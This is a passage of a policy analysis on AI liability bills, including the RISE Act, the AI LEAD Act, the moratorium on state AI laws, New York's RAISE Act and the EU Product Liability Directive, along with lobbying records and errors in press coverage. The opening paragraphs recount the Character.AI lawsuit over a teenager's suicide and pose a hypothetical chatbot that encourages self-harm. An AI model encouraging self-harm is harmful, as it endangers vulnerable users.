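Ekbia also pointed out that the bill has no rule for people who use a chatbot with no professional involved. The best-known case is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued, and a district court treated the chatbot as a product for some of her claims. Before the case reached a jury, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product, so future plaintiffs will have to argue the point again.

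For such families, being left out of this bill is better than being covered by it, because they keep their claims under state law.

The boundary is not always clear, though. Suppose a therapist tells a teenager to talk to a chatbot between sessions, and the chatbot encourages self-harm. The bill's text supports both the developer's likely argument that the therapist was using the product to provide professional services and the family's likely reply that the teenager was the one using it, alone and at night.

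### Proposals that would put more on developers

Hawley and Durbin's AI LEAD Act starts from the opposite premise. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley asks why AI should be any different when parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child. The American Association for Justice endorsed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law Project (2025) also endorsed it.

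The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defective, unreasonably dangerous product, even if it had taken "all possible care". The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Durbin, Hawley Join to Introduce Products Liability Cause of Action Bill* notes that AI systems built into health care settings would also count as products.

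The patient of the careful radiologist would then have someone to sue. The patient would still have to prove that the tool was defective, and one missed tumor does not prove that. In a design case, the patient would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The radiologist would probably count as a "deployer", the bill's term for anyone who uses an AI system for their own or others' purposes. A court would have to dismiss a deployer from the federal suit on request if the developer was a party and could pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified or intentionally misused the product. An ordinary malpractice claim under state law would presumably survive. The bill would also bar enforcement of contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which would answer much of Silvertooth's complaint.

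The two bills would work badly together. The AI LEAD Act lets the plaintiff hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer "cannot otherwise be made to answer for the harm". That clause seems intended for foreign and bankrupt companies, but it could also cover a developer with RISE Act immunity. The careful radiologist might then owe the full $2 million for a defect in someone else's software. The AI LEAD Act would allow the radiologist to seek the money back from the developer, but the developer would presumably claim immunity again.

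That combination is unlikely to arise soon. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists no action on the AI LEAD Act after its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a nearly 300-page discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act on March 18, 2026, but had not formally introduced it two days later. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would expose developers to claims based on negligence, strict liability and warranty, and would allow joint and several liability where developer and deployer both contributed to the harm. Another law firm, Baker Donelson, points out that health care organizations would have to meet the new duties alongside those under existing malpractice law, and that the draft does not address how the new duties would interact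 with the Food and Drug Administration's authority over medical devices.

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a different kind of rule, a duty of care that the commerce secretary would enforce. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. That duty might prevent some injuries, but it would not by itself compensate anyone who was hurt.

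The European Union has gone furthest. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) became law in 2024, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries that defects cause. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Doctors there are in a similar position to the careful radiologist. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains that they are not liable under warranty for a device's technical errors. The patient can still sue the manufacturer, and a doctor's mistake does not reduce that claim. If a defect caused the missed tumor, the manufacturer would owe the patient for the whole loss even if the radiologist was also careless.

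The directive also has a defense closer to Shipkevich's concern than anything in the RISE Act. A manufacturer can generally avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defense. A company that had skipped a cheap test on a common scanner could not use it.

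## Industry's response and the press coverage

AI companies stand to gain the most from the RISE Act's immunity, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have no known public position on the bill. The same is true of three trade associations that often comment on AI legislation (TechNet, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress) and of the American Medical Association, whose members would remain liable for malpractice.

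There is less evidence for Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the software industry group BSA and the American Bar Association. VentureBeat and Transformer quoted none of them on the bill, but they could have published their views elsewhere. Silence would not show that any of them supported or opposed the bill.

### What the lobbying records add

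Organizations that lobby Congress must disclose every quarter which issues they worked on. The AMA's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for April to June 2025 lists dozens of bills and subjects, including the AI provisions of that summer's budget bill, but not the RISE Act (S. 2081). The omission is weak evidence that the AMA was indifferent to the bill, because Lummis introduced it only 18 days before the quarter ended.

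The trial lawyers' association filed a *Lobbying Report* (2026) for January to March 2026 that also omits S. 2081. It lists the AI LEAD Act, the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and even the liability immunity in the Good Samaritan Menstrual Products Act, so the association evidently watches for obscure immunity clauses. But the report also has a general entry for lobbying on AI, including draft legislation on liability, which could cover conversations about the RISE Act.

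The AMA had given its general view on AI liability two years before the bill existed. AAPM (2023), the medical physicists' association, quoted Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, on a federal proposal that he said would make physicians solely liable for harm when they relied on an algorithm. He called this a "market killer" and said liability belonged with "the people who are best suited to mitigate it". He said this might be the developer or the organization that installs the tool, but often not the end user.

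Ehrenfeld's principle fits badly with a bill that protects developers and leaves doctors' liability unchanged. But it doesn't show what the AMA would say about the RISE Act, because he was objecting to a new burden on physicians, and the act would not change their duties. The AMA might also value the documentation that developers would have to give doctors.

VentureBeat predicted that industry lobbyists might seek broader redaction rights and that professional associations would examine how the new documents fit into existing standards of care. There is no record of either happening, and the bill never had a hearing where they might have raised these issues.

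### The moratorium on state AI laws

In the same month, technology companies were publicly seeking a much larger measure, a provision in a House-passed budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025), the provision covered "legal impediments" involving the design, performance, liability and documentation of AI systems. It extended beyond chatbots to statistical models that produce a simple score or recommendation and substantially influence a human decision.

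According to Transformer, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Meta, Google and Microsoft were pushing for the moratorium. *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* (Minkin, 2025) puts federal lobbying by eight large technology companies at $36 million in the first half of 2025, or about $320,000 for each day Congress was in session. That figure covers all their federal lobbying, so it doesn't show how much they spent on the moratorium.

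PYMNTS described the RISE Act as "of a piece with" the moratorium but separate from it. Both would have limited state power over AI, but the RISE Act covers only professional use and requires disclosure in return, while the moratorium would have required nothing of developers. The House text made an exception for general laws that treat AI like comparable systems, so the moratorium would probably not have stopped ordinary negligence claims, which the RISE Act would block. A developer could therefore have wanted both, although none is known to have asked for the RISE Act.

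Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. In *Update from Washington*, Lipsen (2025) told trial lawyers that the House had passed the budget bill by a single vote and that more than 250 state lawmakers had urged Congress to reject the AI provision. Senate Republicans tried to save the moratorium by making it a condition of federal broadband money. In late June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten it to five years.

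TechNet, a group of technology executives, applauded the agreement and said that a pause would give Congress time to pass a national framework. *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of opponents' reactions, includes the Consumer Federation of America's complaint that the senators had made the provision worse for the public and better for AI companies. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

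President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation on December 11, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). NetChoice supported the order, arguing that startups would struggle with a "50-state patchwork of red tape". The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still needed Congress to pass the uniform rules they wanted.

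### New York's RAISE Act

The other dispute that June was over New York's similarly named Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state legislature had just passed. The version that passed would have required the largest AI developers to write and follow safety protocols, and would have barred them from releasing models that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state attorney general could have sought civil penalties. Unlike Lummis's bill, it offered developers no immunity in return and did not let them opt out.

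Several organizations with no known position on the RISE Act took positions on New York's RAISE Act. The Chamber of Progress asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, calling it "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also wanted a veto. The startup argument was weak because the bill covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train advanced models.

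In remarks reported by Transformer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said he had "some concerns" that key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill could harm smaller companies, but he did not ask for a veto. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, alleged that representatives of Andreessen Horowitz were calling New York members of Congress to get them to speak against it. The firm also backed the American Innovators Network, which reportedly planned to spend at least six figures opposing this and other AI bills in the state.

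Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 despite a campaign for a veto, but she first negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's transparency law. The amendments dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

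The contrast with the RISE Act may simply reflect each measure's chance of becoming law. New York's bill needed only a signature, and the moratorium was part of a budget that Republican leaders wanted passed by July 4. Lummis's bill had no cosponsor, so a lobbyist with limited time would probably have ignored it, whatever the client thought of it.

### TechNet on federal transparency rules

Liz O'Bagy, who leads TechNet's AI policy work, said that its members support federal transparency regulations that "foster public trust and accelerate innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). The April article was about H.R. 8094, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure requirements for the largest AI models. Her remark was not an endorsement of that bill or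 the RISE Act.

In June 2026, TechNet's chief executive, Linda Moore, welcomed a draft of the Great American AI Act, the broader proposal behind the FRONTIER Act, in similarly general terms. TechNet said that Americans rightly wanted transparency and accountability, and that the draft should help Congress replace conflicting state rules with national ones.

It is less clear whether TechNet would accept the RISE Act's terms. A company can support "transparency" and still object to publishing a full model specification. Even Don Beyer, the lead Democratic sponsor of H.R. 8094, who consulted AI companies on the bill, said he did not want them "giving away their secret sauce". He wanted some insight into how they train and test their models.

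Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, said H.R. 8094 seemed more concerned with creating "further avenues for litigation" than with transparency. That bill would give companies nothing in return for the added legal risk, while the RISE Act would block many claims over professional use. Levine was not discussing the RISE Act, but his objection suggests why a company might prefer a disclosure law that includes a liability shield.

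### What reporters put first

NBC News was the first to report on the RISE Act. The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* drew on NBC's reporting and quoted a statement that Lummis's office had given NBC. The Independent and PYMNTS both led with protection from lawsuits. Neither story quoted a critic of the bill or anyone from an AI company or a profession the bill would affect.

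CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, opened its June 13 story (republished by cryptonewz, 2025) with new "transparency standards" and emphasized that companies would not have to make their models open source. VentureBeat, which writes for people who buy and run business technology, introduced the bill as AI regulation. Besides Lummis, it quoted only Kokotajlo, who had advised on the draft but also criticized it.

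Transformer described the bill as trading disclosure for protection and singled out its mention of superintelligence as striking. It gave the bill a few lines in a list of policy news and led the issue with the lobbying against New York's RAISE Act. Cointelegraph sought the widest range of opinion, including two professors, a practicing lawyer and Justin Bullock of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Most of the known comments on the bill from outside Lummis's office come from that article and Kokotajlo's posts.

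The Independent could have left readers thinking the bill was a favor to AI companies, while CoinDesk could have left them thinking it was a crackdown. The bill contains both protections for the companies and requirements on them, and each matters only because of the other.

### Errors in the coverage

The Independent's headline is too broad, because the immunity would not apply to consumers' injury claims or to the copyright suits that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta face. The article is more precise and mentions the disclosure requirements in its first sentence.

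PYMNTS reported that the RISE Act would create "a single, federal standard" for liability when professionals use AI, but the bill would create only a single federal immunity. Malpractice law would still vary by state.

VentureBeat's article was the most detailed news story on the bill, but it misstated what happens when a developer misses the 30-day deadline for updating documents. VentureBeat wrote, "Miss the deadline—or act recklessly—and the shield disappears." A developer that updates late loses its immunity only if the delay causes a later harm. An engineering manager who relied on the article might think that publishing a model card on day 31 had exposed the company to every pending claim.

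VentureBeat also said the bill would turn transparency into "a statutory requirement with teeth", but disclosure is only a condition of immunity. The article had explained this correctly a few paragraphs earlier, when it reported Kokotajlo's complaint that companies could opt out. It also advised companies to keep records in case "regulators—or malpractice lawyers—come knocking", but the bill gives regulators no role.

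VentureBeat made a smaller error when it summarized Lummis as holding that neither developers nor professionals should suffer for honest mistakes once both have done their duty. The bill protects only developers, as VentureBeat made clear elsewhere in the same article.

Some of VentureBeat's practical advice is sound. It told engineers to check that every upstream supplier had published its documents before a product went live, and a firm that builds on someone else's model does need that model's specification to qualify. It also warned security teams that published prompts and known failure modes would give attackers "a richer target map". The bill does not solve that problem, because it does not allow redactions for security reasons.

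The idea that the bill compels disclosure may have come from its sponsor. Senator Lummis's office said in a press release that the bill "requires AI developers to publicly disclose model specifications", and both The Independent and PYMNTS repeated the line. CoinDesk wrote that the bill would "mandate transparency from developers". But PYMNTS also quoted a more accurate sentence from Lummis's statement: "Developers may claim safe-harbor immunity only if they publicly release a model card".
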